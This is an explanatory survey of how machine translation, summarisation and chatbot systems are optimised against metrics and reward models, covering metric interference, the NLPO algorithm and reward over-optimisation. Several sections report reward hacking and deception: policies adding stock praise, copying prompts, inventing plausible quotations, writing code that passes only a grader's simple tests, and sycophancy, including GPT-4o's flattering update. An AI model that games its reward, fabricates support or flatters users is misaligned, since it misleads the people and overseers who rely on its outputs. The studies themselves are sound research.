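Professional linguists rated 1,000 sentences and found the system with 5.2 fewer BLEU points clearly better, with differences far beyond chance. The higher-BLEU system translated "Tomorrow's a different beast" as "Morgen ist ein anderes Biest", a word-for-word rendering that makes little sense in German. The other wrote "Morgen ist alles anders" ("tomorrow everything is different"). The n-grams that contributed most to the higher-BLEU system's lead were stock phrases such as "Er sagte, dass" ("he said that").

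This experiment did not use RL. The two systems differed because an ensemble scored better on ordinary BLEU but not on BLEU computed against the paraphrases, and because each system reranked its 50 best candidate translations with weights tuned to its own metric. The result shows that BLEU can mislead developers whatever optimisation method they use.

### Metric interference

Neural metrics agree with human judgments better than BLEU does, and developers now use them to filter training data, train models and choose among finished translations. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call it metric interference when the same metric, or a related one, both shapes a system's output and evaluates it.

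Their clearest case is minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, a form of reranking. The system samples a set $C$ of candidate translations and outputs the one that is most similar to the others on average, according to a metric $M$:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in C}\ \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{y' \in C} M(y, y')$$

Each candidate serves in turn as a stand-in reference. Pombal and colleagues applied this method to 20 candidates per sentence from a 7-billion-parameter translation model, using BLEURT and COMET, two neural metrics also trained on human ratings. The table gives the English–Chinese results and includes chrF, which counts shared character sequences, as a further check.

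| Choice of output | COMET | BLEURT | BLEU | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest token at each step | 87.22 | 72.89 | 44.46 | 43.23 |
| MBR with COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 40.21 | 39.75 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 39.14 | 38.91 |

When either neural metric was used to select the output, its own score rose, the other neural metric fell slightly, and the two overlap metrics fell by about four points or more. The rise in COMET can't show that the translations got better, because COMET was used to select them, and given what Freitag and colleagues found, the drop in BLEU doesn't show that they got worse.

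Human raters have evaluated a closely related system, which used COMET for MBR decoding at WMT24, the 2024 edition of an annual translation competition. It came first in all eleven language pairs by automatic metrics, but not by human judgement. Pombal and colleagues compared its English–Chinese translations with those of rivals that hadn't used COMET, and found its COMET scores were inflated relative to the human ratings.

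The usual precaution is to evaluate with a different neural metric, but that didn't help here. In comparisons that involved the COMET-reranked system, COMET's agreement with human preferences was 0.828, while two alternatives, XCOMET and MetricX, reached 0.820 and 0.822. These metrics were trained on similar data and share many errors. Pombal and colleagues propose a correction that uses a translation's scores on several other metrics to predict its COMET score, based on how the metrics relate in systems without interference. The main version left overall agreement at 0.828 and raised it from 0.678 to 0.685 for comparisons with the strongest rivals. One variant reached 0.866, but it was the best of many tried on the same test data.

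### Reranking and training have different limits

Reranking and RL can both produce outputs that score high on a metric but that people don't judge to be good, so the effects of reranking are easy to mistake for a failure of RL. But reranking doesn't change the model's weights and can select only from what the model has already written. With 20 candidates, the chance of outputting any particular text is at most 20 times its original probability, so a nonsensical sentence with a probability of one in a billion stays below one in 50 million. RL training has no such limit, because each update makes high-scoring texts more likely to appear in the next batch.

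One would therefore expect reranking to inflate the scores of plausible translations, and training to be capable of producing absurd ones. Consistent with this, Pombal and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Yan and colleagues in which models optimised for BLEURT produced absurd translations that scored highly. The extreme form is a universal translation, a single text that scores highly whatever the source sentence. BLEU and ROUGE are less vulnerable to this, because a fixed text shares few n-grams with most references.

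Shu and colleagues saw no such collapse when they trained on the same metric two years earlier. They trained for only one or two passes through the data, kept the checkpoint with the best validation score, and rewarded only candidates that the model already ranked among its top ten. Those choices probably kept the search close to ordinary translations.

Filtering training data with a metric is an even milder way to optimize for it. When Pombal and colleagues used neural metrics to select 80,000 training examples from 10 million, each metric gave its highest score to the model trained on the examples it had selected. But most other metrics also scored these models higher than a model trained on randomly selected examples, so at least some of the gain was probably real.

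### The WMT25 rankings

The organisers of the 2025 competition had to rank systems that might have been built with the same metrics used in the ranking. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, combined three trained metrics with two language-model judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A. They put the scores on a common scale, averaged them and converted the averages to ranks from 1 (best) to the number of systems. They included the judges partly to offset the advantage of systems that rerank with trained metrics, but note that some teams had already used the same judging method as a reward model.

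The trained metrics, such as XCOMET and CometKiwi, disagree with the judges about some systems, including those in the table below.

| System | Automatic rank | XCOMET | CometKiwi | GPT-4.1 as judge | Command A as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *English to Egyptian Arabic* | | | | | |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1.0 | 0.388 | 0.658 | 75.0 | 76.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.6 | 0.267 | 0.552 | 84.5 | 79.5 |
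| GPT-4.1 | 6.5 | 0.265 | 0.534 | 84.1 | 78.4 |
| *English to Czech* | | | | | |
| Laniqo | 8.6 | 0.608 | 0.643 | 69.9 | 67.3 |
| Claude 4 | 8.8 | 0.522 | 0.606 | 83.0 | 78.6 |

Laniqo and Claude 4 have almost the same rank for opposite reasons. Tuning on trained metrics would produce Laniqo's pattern, but the scores alone aren't enough to establish that cause. The judges' scores could be wrong instead, and GPT-4.1 may score its own translations too highly. Trained metrics may also be less reliable for Egyptian Arabic than for languages with more rated data.

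Human ratings take precedence over automatic metrics at WMT. *Preliminary Ranking* warns that its results may favour systems that rerank and that the human ranking will replace them. According to *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (2025), professional annotators then marked errors in the selected systems' translations. But the automatic ranking still influenced the outcome, because the budget covered only about 18 systems per language pair. Kocmi and colleagues chose the eight highest-ranked systems built from open models of limited size, then filled the remaining places from the top of the overall automatic ranking. If the metrics underrated a system badly enough, annotators did not evaluate it, and its automatic rank became its official result.

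### Using metrics to stretch human ratings

People can't rate every output, so a metric remains useful if its errors can be measured. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, estimate the difference in quality between two systems from a small set of $L$ sentences with human ratings and a larger set of $U$ sentences with only metric scores:

$$\hat\delta = \frac{\lambda}{U}\sum_{j \in U} \Delta F_j \;+\; \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j \in L}\big(\Delta Y_j - \lambda\,\Delta F_j\big)$$

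For sentence $j$, $\Delta F_j$ is the difference between the two systems' metric scores and $\Delta Y_j$ is the difference between their human ratings. The constant $\lambda$ is the weight on the metric. Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and a reranked system leads by 2 points on the metric, both on the large set and on the rated sentences, but by only 0.5 points in the human ratings. The second term is then 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, and the estimate is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. The metric's bias cancels if the rated sentences are a random sample.

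The benefit is that fewer human ratings are needed. When the unrated set is much larger than the rated one, the fraction of ratings saved is about the square of the correlation between $\Delta F$ and $\Delta Y$. A correlation of 0.6 saves 36% of the ratings, and one of 0.2 saves only 4%. Interference weakens this correlation, so a metric that was used as a reward will usually save fewer ratings when the developer evaluates the resulting model.

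## The GRUE benchmark and the NLPO algorithm

The early translation and summarisation runs used different software, tasks and metrics, so their results were hard to compare. In 2022, after Choshen and colleagues had cast doubt on the approach, Ramamurthy and colleagues asked whether RL was practical for language tasks. They released a software library called RL4LMs, a benchmark called GRUE and an algorithm called Natural Language Policy Optimization (NLPO), which stops the policy from sampling unlikely tokens during training.

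### One library and seven tasks

RL4LMs connects language models from the Hugging Face library to RL algorithms from Stable-Baselines3, another open library. Developers can change the model, task, reward or algorithm without changing the others. The first release offered four algorithms, including PPO and NLPO, along with 16 metrics and rewards.

GRUE stands for General Reinforced-language Understanding Evaluation. The paper's abstract counts six tasks, but the benchmark has seven.

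| Dataset | What the model writes | Task metrics include | Naturalness metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | A positive continuation of a film review | Sentiment classifier | Perplexity |
| CommonGen | A sentence using a given set of words | METEOR, CIDEr, share of words used | SPICE |
| CNN/Daily Mail | A news summary | ROUGE, METEOR, factual consistency | BERTScore |
| ToTTo | A description of highlighted table cells | SacreBLEU, PARENT | BLEURT |
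| WMT-16 | A German translation of English text | BLEU, chrF, METEOR | BERTScore |
| NarrativeQA | An answer to a question about a story | ROUGE, BLEU, METEOR | BERTScore |
| DailyDialog | The next turn in a conversation | METEOR, intent classifier | BERTScore |

METEOR counts matching words, including synonyms and other forms of a word. BERTScore uses a neural network to compare the meanings of words in the two texts.

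Each run trains on one reward, usually a single metric, but GRUE scores the result on all the metrics for the task, including naturalness. A model that raises one score by writing nonsense should therefore lose points on the others. This protection is only partial because most of the summarisation metrics measure overlap with the same reference, so a stray word that occurs in the reference can raise several scores at once.

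Training on a metric also isn't always the best way to raise it. On ToTTo, PPO reached a SacreBLEU score of 8.6 when SacreBLEU was the reward and 14.4 when METEOR was. This is likely because BLEU is close to zero for any sentence that shares no four-word sequence with the reference. Many outputs then get almost the same reward, so the policy has little to learn from.

Ramamurthy and colleagues used GPT-2 (117 million weights) for the film reviews and T5-base (220 million) for the other tasks. They compared supervised training, PPO, NLPO, and each RL method applied after supervised training. They left out REINFORCE because earlier work had found PPO superior, but later language-model experiments by Ahmadian and colleagues contradict that finding.

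### NLPO step by step

T5 chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 32,000, and GPT-2's vocabulary is larger still. Most RL algorithms were designed for far fewer possible actions. Ramamurthy and colleagues hypothesised that the number of actions is a core cause of instability, and designed NLPO to reduce it:

1. The software stores a copy of the current policy and keeps it fixed for $\mu$ rounds of training.
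2. At each position in the text, it finds the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability under the copy exceeds $p$, normally 0.9. This is the rule used in top-p sampling.
3. It sets the current policy's probability for every other token to zero, rescales the rest to add up to one, and samples the next token from them.
4. It scores the finished text, subtracts the KL penalty, and updates the policy and the value function as in PPO.
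5. After $\mu$ rounds, it replaces the stored copy with the latest policy.

If $V_p(s)$ is the set of tokens kept after the text $s$, the sampling probability of token $a$ is

$$\pi_{\text{mask}}(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\sum_{b \in V_p(s)} \pi_\theta(b \mid s)} \quad \text{if } a \in V_p(s), \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

Suppose the stored copy gives "great" a probability of 0.50, "good" 0.30, "fine" 0.15 and all other tokens a combined 0.05. The first two add up to only 0.80, so the set also includes "fine". If the current policy gives the three words 0.60, 0.20 and 0.10, NLPO samples them with probabilities of 0.67, 0.22 and 0.11.

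A token outside the set, however good, can't appear in any sample until the software makes a new copy. Before then, its probability can rise only as a side effect of updates to other tokens.

### Results on film reviews

In the film-review task, GPT-2 receives up to 64 tokens of a review and writes 48 more. The reward is a classifier's rating, from 0 to 1, of how positive the text is. Perplexity measures how well an ordinary GPT-2 predicts the text, with lower values meaning better prediction. The scores are averages over five random seeds.

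| Training | Sentiment | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.489 | 32.2 |
| Supervised | 0.539 | 35.5 |
| PPO | 0.602 | 33.8 |
| NLPO | 0.611 | 33.8 |
| Supervised, then PPO | 0.626 | 35.0 |
| Supervised, then NLPO | 0.620 | 34.8 |
| PPO without the KL penalty | 0.838 | 41.9 |
| NLPO without the KL penalty | 0.858 | 41.4 |

NLPO's lead of 0.009 over PPO is only weak evidence that NLPO is better. The standard deviations across seeds were 0.012 for PPO and 0.023 for NLPO, so the standard error of the difference is about 0.012.

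Removing the KL penalty had a far larger effect than changing the algorithm. The policy learned to add phrases such as "I highly recommend this movie to all!" whatever the review was about. Under PPO, the proportion of word pairs that were distinct fell from 0.278 to 0.197. Results also became less repeatable, with a standard deviation in sentiment of 0.061.

NLPO's mask did not prevent this. The mask is based on successive copies of the policy, so once the policy learns to favor stock praise, the mask no longer excludes it. The KL penalty, by contrast, always compares the policy with the model from before RL. In these runs, the software adjusted the penalty's coefficient by up to 4% per round to keep the divergence near a target. With PPO, a strict target of 0.02 gave a sentiment score of 0.546, compared with 0.602 for a target of 0.1.

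Ramamurthy and colleagues used the same task to compare two ways of using labelled data. PPO scored 0.598 with a reward classifier trained on 2,000 labelled reviews, while supervised training on 10,000 positive reviews scored 0.539. They conclude that using data to improve the reward can be more efficient than collecting examples for supervised training. However, the test score came from a classifier of the same kind, trained on the full set of labels, so the comparison is biased towards RL.

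### Does a large vocabulary cause the instability?

If the size of the vocabulary were the main problem, a stricter mask should help more. Ramamurthy and colleagues tested five values of $p$ on the film reviews:

| $p$ | Sentiment | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.579 | 32.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.588 | 32.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.588 | 32.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.619 | 32.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.637 | 32.7 |
| 1.0 (ordinary PPO) | 0.605 | 33.5 |

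The mildest mask gave the best sentiment score, 0.637 compared with 0.605 for PPO, and the three strictest scored below PPO. All the masks lowered perplexity by about one point. The 0.032 gap in sentiment is more than twice its standard error, so a mild mask may well help. But 0.637 was the best of several NLPO results compared on the same validation data, and choosing the best of several scores tends to exaggerate an advantage.

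The age of the stored copy mattered about as much as the strictness of the mask. With $p = 0.9$, renewing the copy every round gave a sentiment score of 0.594, compared with 0.622 for every 10 rounds, 0.637 for every 20 and 0.603 for every 50. A fresh mask removes tens of thousands of tokens, as an older one does, but it did not improve sentiment over PPO. Ramamurthy and colleagues suggest that NLPO works mainly because the older copy, which has already learned something about the task, acts as an additional constraint on the policy. Such a constraint could also help when the vocabulary is small.

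In some tasks, the PPO baseline also excluded most of the vocabulary. In the summarisation runs, it sampled from only the 50 or 100 most likely tokens at each position. The choice between 50 and 100 changed ROUGE-1 by at most 0.8 points on a 100-point scale, and 100 did better in four of six comparisons. The summarisation results therefore compare NLPO with a baseline that was already limited to at most 100 tokens, rather than one that chose among all 32,000.

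These ablations give little support to the vocabulary hypothesis. They fit better with Ahmadian and colleagues' argument that a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens. Razin and colleagues also found that RL could stall with only a few labels and exact gradients, so the problem doesn't require a large vocabulary.

### Discounting, dropout and sampling

The discount factor $\gamma$ reduces the credit a token gets for later rewards. A token that is $n$ places before the end gets $\gamma^n$ times the final reward. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and 48 tokens, the first token gets about 9% of it. With $\gamma = 1$, every token gets the full reward, which corresponds to treating the whole text as one action.

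For PPO on the film reviews, raising $\gamma$ from 0.95 to 1 increased sentiment from 0.605 to 0.651 but also increased perplexity from 33.5 to 41.0. For NLPO, the same change lowered sentiment slightly, from 0.637 to 0.624, and raised perplexity from 32.7 to 43.7. With $\gamma = 0.5$, only the last few tokens got any noticeable credit, and the trained models were barely better than the GPT-2 model they started from.

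Ramamurthy and colleagues conclude that discounting is at least sometimes better for language generation than treating a whole text as one action, but their evidence comes from very short texts. With the same discount factor of 0.95, a token 1,000 places before the end of a solution would get only about $5 \times 10^{-23}$ of the final reward, so a reasoning model would learn almost nothing about its early steps.

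Dropout, a common technique in supervised training, randomly switches off parts of the network at each step. In these RL runs, it often made the training loss diverge, probably because it disturbs PPO's importance ratio, which is a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. If dropout switches off different parts of the network for the two probabilities, the ratio changes even when the weights haven't.

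The sampling method also had to match between training and use, especially in translation. When it didn't, models earned high rewards in training but scored poorly on the test metrics. This makes the CommonGen and ToTTo results harder to interpret, because the policy trained on random samples from its likely tokens, but the evaluation used beam search, which looks for a high-probability sentence by extending several candidates at once.

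### Supervised training before RL

Whether RL worked at all depended heavily on the starting model. T5 could already summarise news fairly well, but its untrained scores on CommonGen and ToTTo were very low. When Ramamurthy and colleagues asked T5 for a sentence with "apron", "cut", "hat", "kitchen" and "sausage", it repeated the request. After NLPO without supervised training, it produced "sausage cut hat cut hat cut apron cut hat".

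Copying the prompt is a form of reward hacking here, because the reference sentences contain the same words. A penalty of 1 for repeating sequences from the prompt reduced the reward for copying but did not solve the problem. The KL penalty made the problem worse by keeping the policy close to a model that tended to copy. NLPO's mask has a similar weakness, since it removes useful tokens if the starting model assigns them low probability.

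The table shows CommonGen results with METEOR as the RL reward. CIDEr and SPICE are metrics developed for image captions.

| Training | METEOR | CIDEr | SPICE | Required words used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.203 | 6.2 | 0.115 | 91.1% |
| PPO | 0.220 | 7.3 | 0.161 | 79.7% |
| NLPO | 0.235 | 8.7 | 0.173 | 82.0% |
| Supervised | 0.321 | 16.4 | 0.299 | 94.5% |
| Supervised, then PPO | 0.327 | 16.8 | 0.295 | 97.7% |
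| Supervised, then NLPO | 0.326 | 16.6 | 0.292 | 97.4% |

Supervised training made by far the largest difference. RL afterwards raised the task metrics slightly but lowered SPICE, the naturalness metric. The outputs show this trade-off. The supervised model wrote "A man is cutting sausage on an apron in a kitchen", leaving out the hat. After NLPO, the model used all five words in "A man cuts sausage in a hat on an apron in the kitchen."

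METEOR was also an unusually favourable reward for NLPO on this task. Without supervised training, NLPO scored lower than PPO on CIDEr with each of the other five rewards.

Supervised training followed by RL scored higher on the automatic metrics than supervised training alone on every task except DailyDialog. On ToTTo, a model with 220 million weights trained this way with NLPO outscored every model on the public leaderboard at the time, including supervised models with 3 billion. That comparison used PARENT, which was also one of the rewards tried on ToTTo, so it isn't a neutral test of quality.

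### What human raters saw

Ramamurthy and colleagues collected human ratings for five of the seven tasks. They recruited crowd workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, and 56 people passed the qualification round. Three workers rated each text for how well it did the task and how well it was written. The table gives the average ratings for three of the tasks, where higher is better. The PPO and NLPO models had a KL penalty.

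| Training | Reviews: coherence | Reviews: positivity | CommonGen: coherence | CommonGen: common sense | News: coherence | News: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.60 | 3.10 | 2.15 | 2.29 | 3.73 | 3.69 |
| PPO | 3.46 | 3.58 | 2.84 | 3.03 | 3.94 | 3.76 |
| NLPO | 3.49 | 3.61 | 2.00 | 2.13 | 4.03 | 3.83 |
| Supervised | 3.51 | 3.43 | 4.39 | 4.21 | 4.25 | 3.99 |
| Supervised, then PPO | 3.45 | 3.64 | 4.14 | 4.03 | 4.21 | 3.97 |
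| Supervised, then NLPO | 3.48 | 3.73 | 4.25 | 4.16 | 4.30 | 3.98 |
| Human-written text | 4.13 | 3.01 | – | – | 3.89 | 3.77 |

The raters often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than by chance, ranged from 0.12 to 0.31 on the reviews and was 0.002 for the common-sense ratings of one CommonGen system. Averages over 150 or 300 ratings can still show large differences, but not small ones.

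Human ratings and automated metrics mostly agreed when differences were large. Without the KL penalty, PPO's reviews were more positive (4.36) but less coherent (3.16). Raters also confirmed that CommonGen needs supervised training first. The ratings were less clear on whether RL beat supervised training on the reviews, since PPO's lead of 0.15 in positivity was not statistically significant.

The task metrics and human ratings disagree most clearly on CommonGen. The metrics favoured supervised training followed by RL, but people gave higher ratings to supervised training alone. Its lead over the PPO version was 0.25 for coherence and 0.19 for common sense, both borderline significant. Its lead over the NLPO version could be due to chance. The disagreement may be partly because the raters didn't see the list of required words, so they couldn't reward a model for using more of them.

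Ramamurthy and colleagues report that the metrics favoured supervised training plus PPO over supervised training alone on all five tasks, but that people preferred supervised training alone on two of them. Their summary table marks CommonGen and DailyDialog as the tasks where people did not favour adding RL. The table also shows that the metrics did not favour adding RL on DailyDialog, so that task is not a clear case of metric mismatch.

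For news summaries, RL after supervised training raised ROUGE-1 from 41.1 to as much as 42.9, while the human ratings barely changed. Workers had to keep the page open for 15 seconds but didn't have to read the whole article, so they may have missed factual errors. One summary from the supervised model with PPO began "Caley beat Celtic 1-0 in their Scottish Cup encounter at the Etihad". In the article, the score was 3–2 and the match was at Hampden. The workers also gave the human-written summaries low ratings, which suggests that they were judging mainly how smoothly the text read.

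The paper reports that people significantly preferred NLPO to PPO after supervised training, but the statistics look wrong. The paper used Tukey's test, which compares all pairs of systems using a shared estimate of the noise. If every system has the same number of ratings, a larger difference should have a smaller p-value. For CommonGen, however, the paper gives a p-value of 0.008 for a difference of 0.113 and 0.601 for a difference of 0.140. For news quality, it gives 0.009 for a difference of just 0.013. The ratings may come from separate analyses, but as published they aren't good evidence that people can tell the two methods apart.

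### A reward learned from human choices

The study also tested a reward based directly on human preferences. Workers compared 417 pairs of CommonGen sentences, each with one sentence from the supervised model and one from the model also trained with NLPO. The study used about 250 of these pairs to train T5-11B, a model with 11 billion weights, to predict which sentence most workers preferred. Given one preferred and one rejected sentence from the test data, T5-11B would score the preferred one higher about 69.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

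The new reward added this prediction to METEOR:

$$r = \text{METEOR} + \frac{\text{preference}}{1 + m}$$

where $m$ is the number of required words missing from the sentence. Leaving out one word halves the preference term. Without this division, a model could earn a high preference score by writing a smooth sentence that ignored an awkward word.

People preferred the resulting model slightly more often, choosing it in 682 cases (53.7%) and a model trained on METEOR alone in 587. Ramamurthy and colleagues report a p-value below 0.01, which matches a calculation that treats all 1,269 choices as independent. If three workers judged each pair, as in the first round, their choices were partly related and the evidence is somewhat weaker. The result still suggests that even a few hundred human comparisons can add something METEOR lacks.

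### Sampling masks after NLPO

The GRUE experiments used one small model per task, so they can't separate the effect of the task from that of the model, or show whether NLPO would help larger models. The runs were also short. If each training step is one token, as in the paper's description of text generation, a film-review run covered only about 1,300 continuations, a tiny fraction of the number of answers sampled in the DeepSeekMath run.

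Independent evidence for NLPO is hard to find. *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack* (2024), a paper on using paraphrases to find inputs that a model handles badly, describes NLPO and its advantages over PPO in an appendix, but it follows the original paper's reasoning without testing it anew.

At least one large system still restricts sampling to likely tokens, though for a different reason. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek's report on a reasoning and agent model, describes using top-p sampling during RL so that extremely unlikely tokens don't become training targets. The training software then reuses the recorded list of available tokens, a step called Keep Sampling Mask.

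Without that step, the importance ratio would be wrong even before the first update. NLPO's published pseudocode computes the ratio from the policy's unmasked probabilities, although the samples come from the masked distribution.

The recorded mask also changes what the policy learns. When an update raises a sampled token's probability under the mask, it lowers only the probabilities of the other tokens the mask allows. It does not directly affect the excluded tokens, so they can keep their small share of the unrestricted distribution. A model trained this way may therefore still need top-p sampling after training, which fits the earlier finding that training and evaluation should use the same sampling method.

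*DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that top-p sampling with the recorded mask helps preserve language consistency during RL, but gives no measurements that isolate the mask's effect. Its argument doesn't depend on the size of the vocabulary.

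## Reward models and AI judges as rewards

BLEU and ROUGE need a reference text, which most requests to a chatbot don't have, whereas a reward model needs only a record of which outputs people preferred. In the GRUE study, a few hundred preferences were enough to train a reward model that improved on METEOR, and chatbot developers collect far more. A reward model is still a proxy for human judgement, and its errors matter more the longer a policy trains against it.

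### Fitting a reward model to human choices

A reward model is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs one number, the score $r(x,y)$ of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Labellers see two answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and pick the better one. The predicted probability that they pick $y_1$ follows the formula from the summarisation example at the start, known as the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

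Training minimises the negative log probability of the labellers' choices. If the first answer has a 71% predicted probability of being chosen, as in that example, the loss is 0.34 when the labeller picks it and 1.24 when they pick the second. In the second case, the update brings the two scores closer together. The scores have no natural zero and no upper limit.

Human comparisons determine a reward model's scores only for text like what the labellers saw. On other text the model extrapolates, and its errors can be much larger. As with translation metrics, RL pushes the policy towards text that the reward model scores too highly, and after enough updates the policy mostly writes text unlike anything in the comparison data. A KL penalty slows this drift but doesn't correct the reward model's errors.

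### Summaries that got better and then worse

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) measured this with human labellers in an early study, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and trained GPT-3-style models with PPO. Labellers preferred the summaries of an RL model with 1.3 billion weights to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. On pairs of summaries from an RL model, the reward model agreed with labellers 62% of the time, while ROUGE agreed about 50% of the time, which is no better than chance.

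Stiennon and colleagues then trained a series of policies against an earlier version of the reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths. Policies that moved slightly away from the supervised model wrote better summaries. Those that moved further wrote worse summaries than the reward model predicted, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries.

Human labels are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the labellers with a reward model of 6 billion weights. Its "gold" score counted as the true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on those labels. When they trained a policy against a proxy with PPO, the gold score followed the curve

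$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$$

where $\pi_{\text{init}}$ is the policy before RL. The constant $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how fast it erodes. The curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and is back at its starting value at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, which is 2.7 times as far out. With $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.3$, for example, the gain peaks at 2.2 when $d$ is 7.4 and is gone when $d$ is 20. The formula can't be right very near the start, where its slope is infinite.

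Larger proxies had about the same $\alpha$ and a smaller $\beta$, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. The gold score rose less for a policy with 6 billion weights than for one with 1.2 billion, but it peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for both. Adding a KL penalty only made the policy stop earlier on the same curve of gold score against KL divergence, although Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings.

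If a proxy's score were the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, as in the simple model of translation metrics, optimising it would raise the true quality less than it raised the score, but would never lower it. Because the gold score fell, the proxies' errors must have had some other form. For example, they may have grown as the policy moved away from the comparison data.

### How much optimisation the data can support

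Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Four years later, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. In their theory, the largest possible gain is roughly

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log M\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality among answers, $K$ is the KL divergence from the original policy and $M$ is the number of comparisons. The best of $N$ random draws from a normal distribution is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the average, and choosing it costs a divergence of about $\log N$. This gives the limit in $K$. The limit in $M$ arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, so the data can't identify anything better than the best of those. Once $K$ passes $\log M$, the policy is moving further than the data can guide it.

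They tested the formula with a 70-billion-weight Llama reward model as the gold standard and Qwen3 proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for the exact formula. If the gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about a quarter.

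Aouad and colleagues picked the best of up to 8,192 answers from a fixed model, or gave more weight to answers with high proxy scores, without training any policies with RL. Picking the best answer limited the divergence to about 8, but RL doesn't have this limit.

There is little evidence on how policy size affects over-optimisation. According to a summary in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), the finding that policy size matters little comes from tests of only two sizes. In another study, a 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimised less than a 1-billion-parameter one. That study used direct alignment methods such as DPO, which train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that these methods also degrade when the policy moves too far, so leaving out the reward model doesn't remove the problem.

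### Length, confidence and agreement

Some reward model errors come from the labellers. Suppose they pick the longer of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time. The best Bradley–Terry fit then gives the longer answer a reward that is higher by $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. This accurately describes the labellers' preferences, but a policy can gain the extra 0.41 on every prompt by writing more.

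A reward model can also favour length more than people do. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers make small edits that improved summaries. When an edit made the summary shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time. Their RL policies wrote longer summaries, and controlling for length reduced how often people preferred those summaries by about 5 percentage points.

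Confident and agreeable answers can benefit in the same way. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, cite studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or wordy. They then tested whether RL from human feedback (RLHF) makes wrong answers more convincing. For questions about long stories, a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model chose between two answers and argued for its choice, and people had three minutes to decide whether it was right. For programming problems, people had ten minutes to check a program. The programming reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

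| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs approved before RL | Wrong outputs approved after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The reading model learned to support wrong choices with invented but plausible quotations and statistics. One program written after RL passed every test its human evaluator devised but only 26.8% of the full test set. The corresponding program from before RL passed 58.3%, and its errors were easier to catch because it was more readable and failed an obvious test.

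Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The code had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the reading examples no longer contained the information needed to answer. The reward models never received the story, so they could reward only how convincing an argument sounded. When the researchers restored the full stories, switched to a newer Llama model and made some smaller changes, RL raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

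This weakens the reading result considerably, because the result shows what a policy learns when the reward contains almost no information about correctness, which a competent developer would try to avoid. But Chandna and colleagues reran only the version with the general reward model and didn't repeat the human evaluation. The programming result is better supported because simple tests do measure correctness to some extent, even though about a third of the problem descriptions were cut off there too. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, and that this has already happened in a product trained on user feedback.

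*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* cites several studies that found more sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in larger models. In one family of models that process images, the measured rate rose from 72.4% with 7 billion weights to 95.3% with 72 billion.

### Two cases from OpenAI

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

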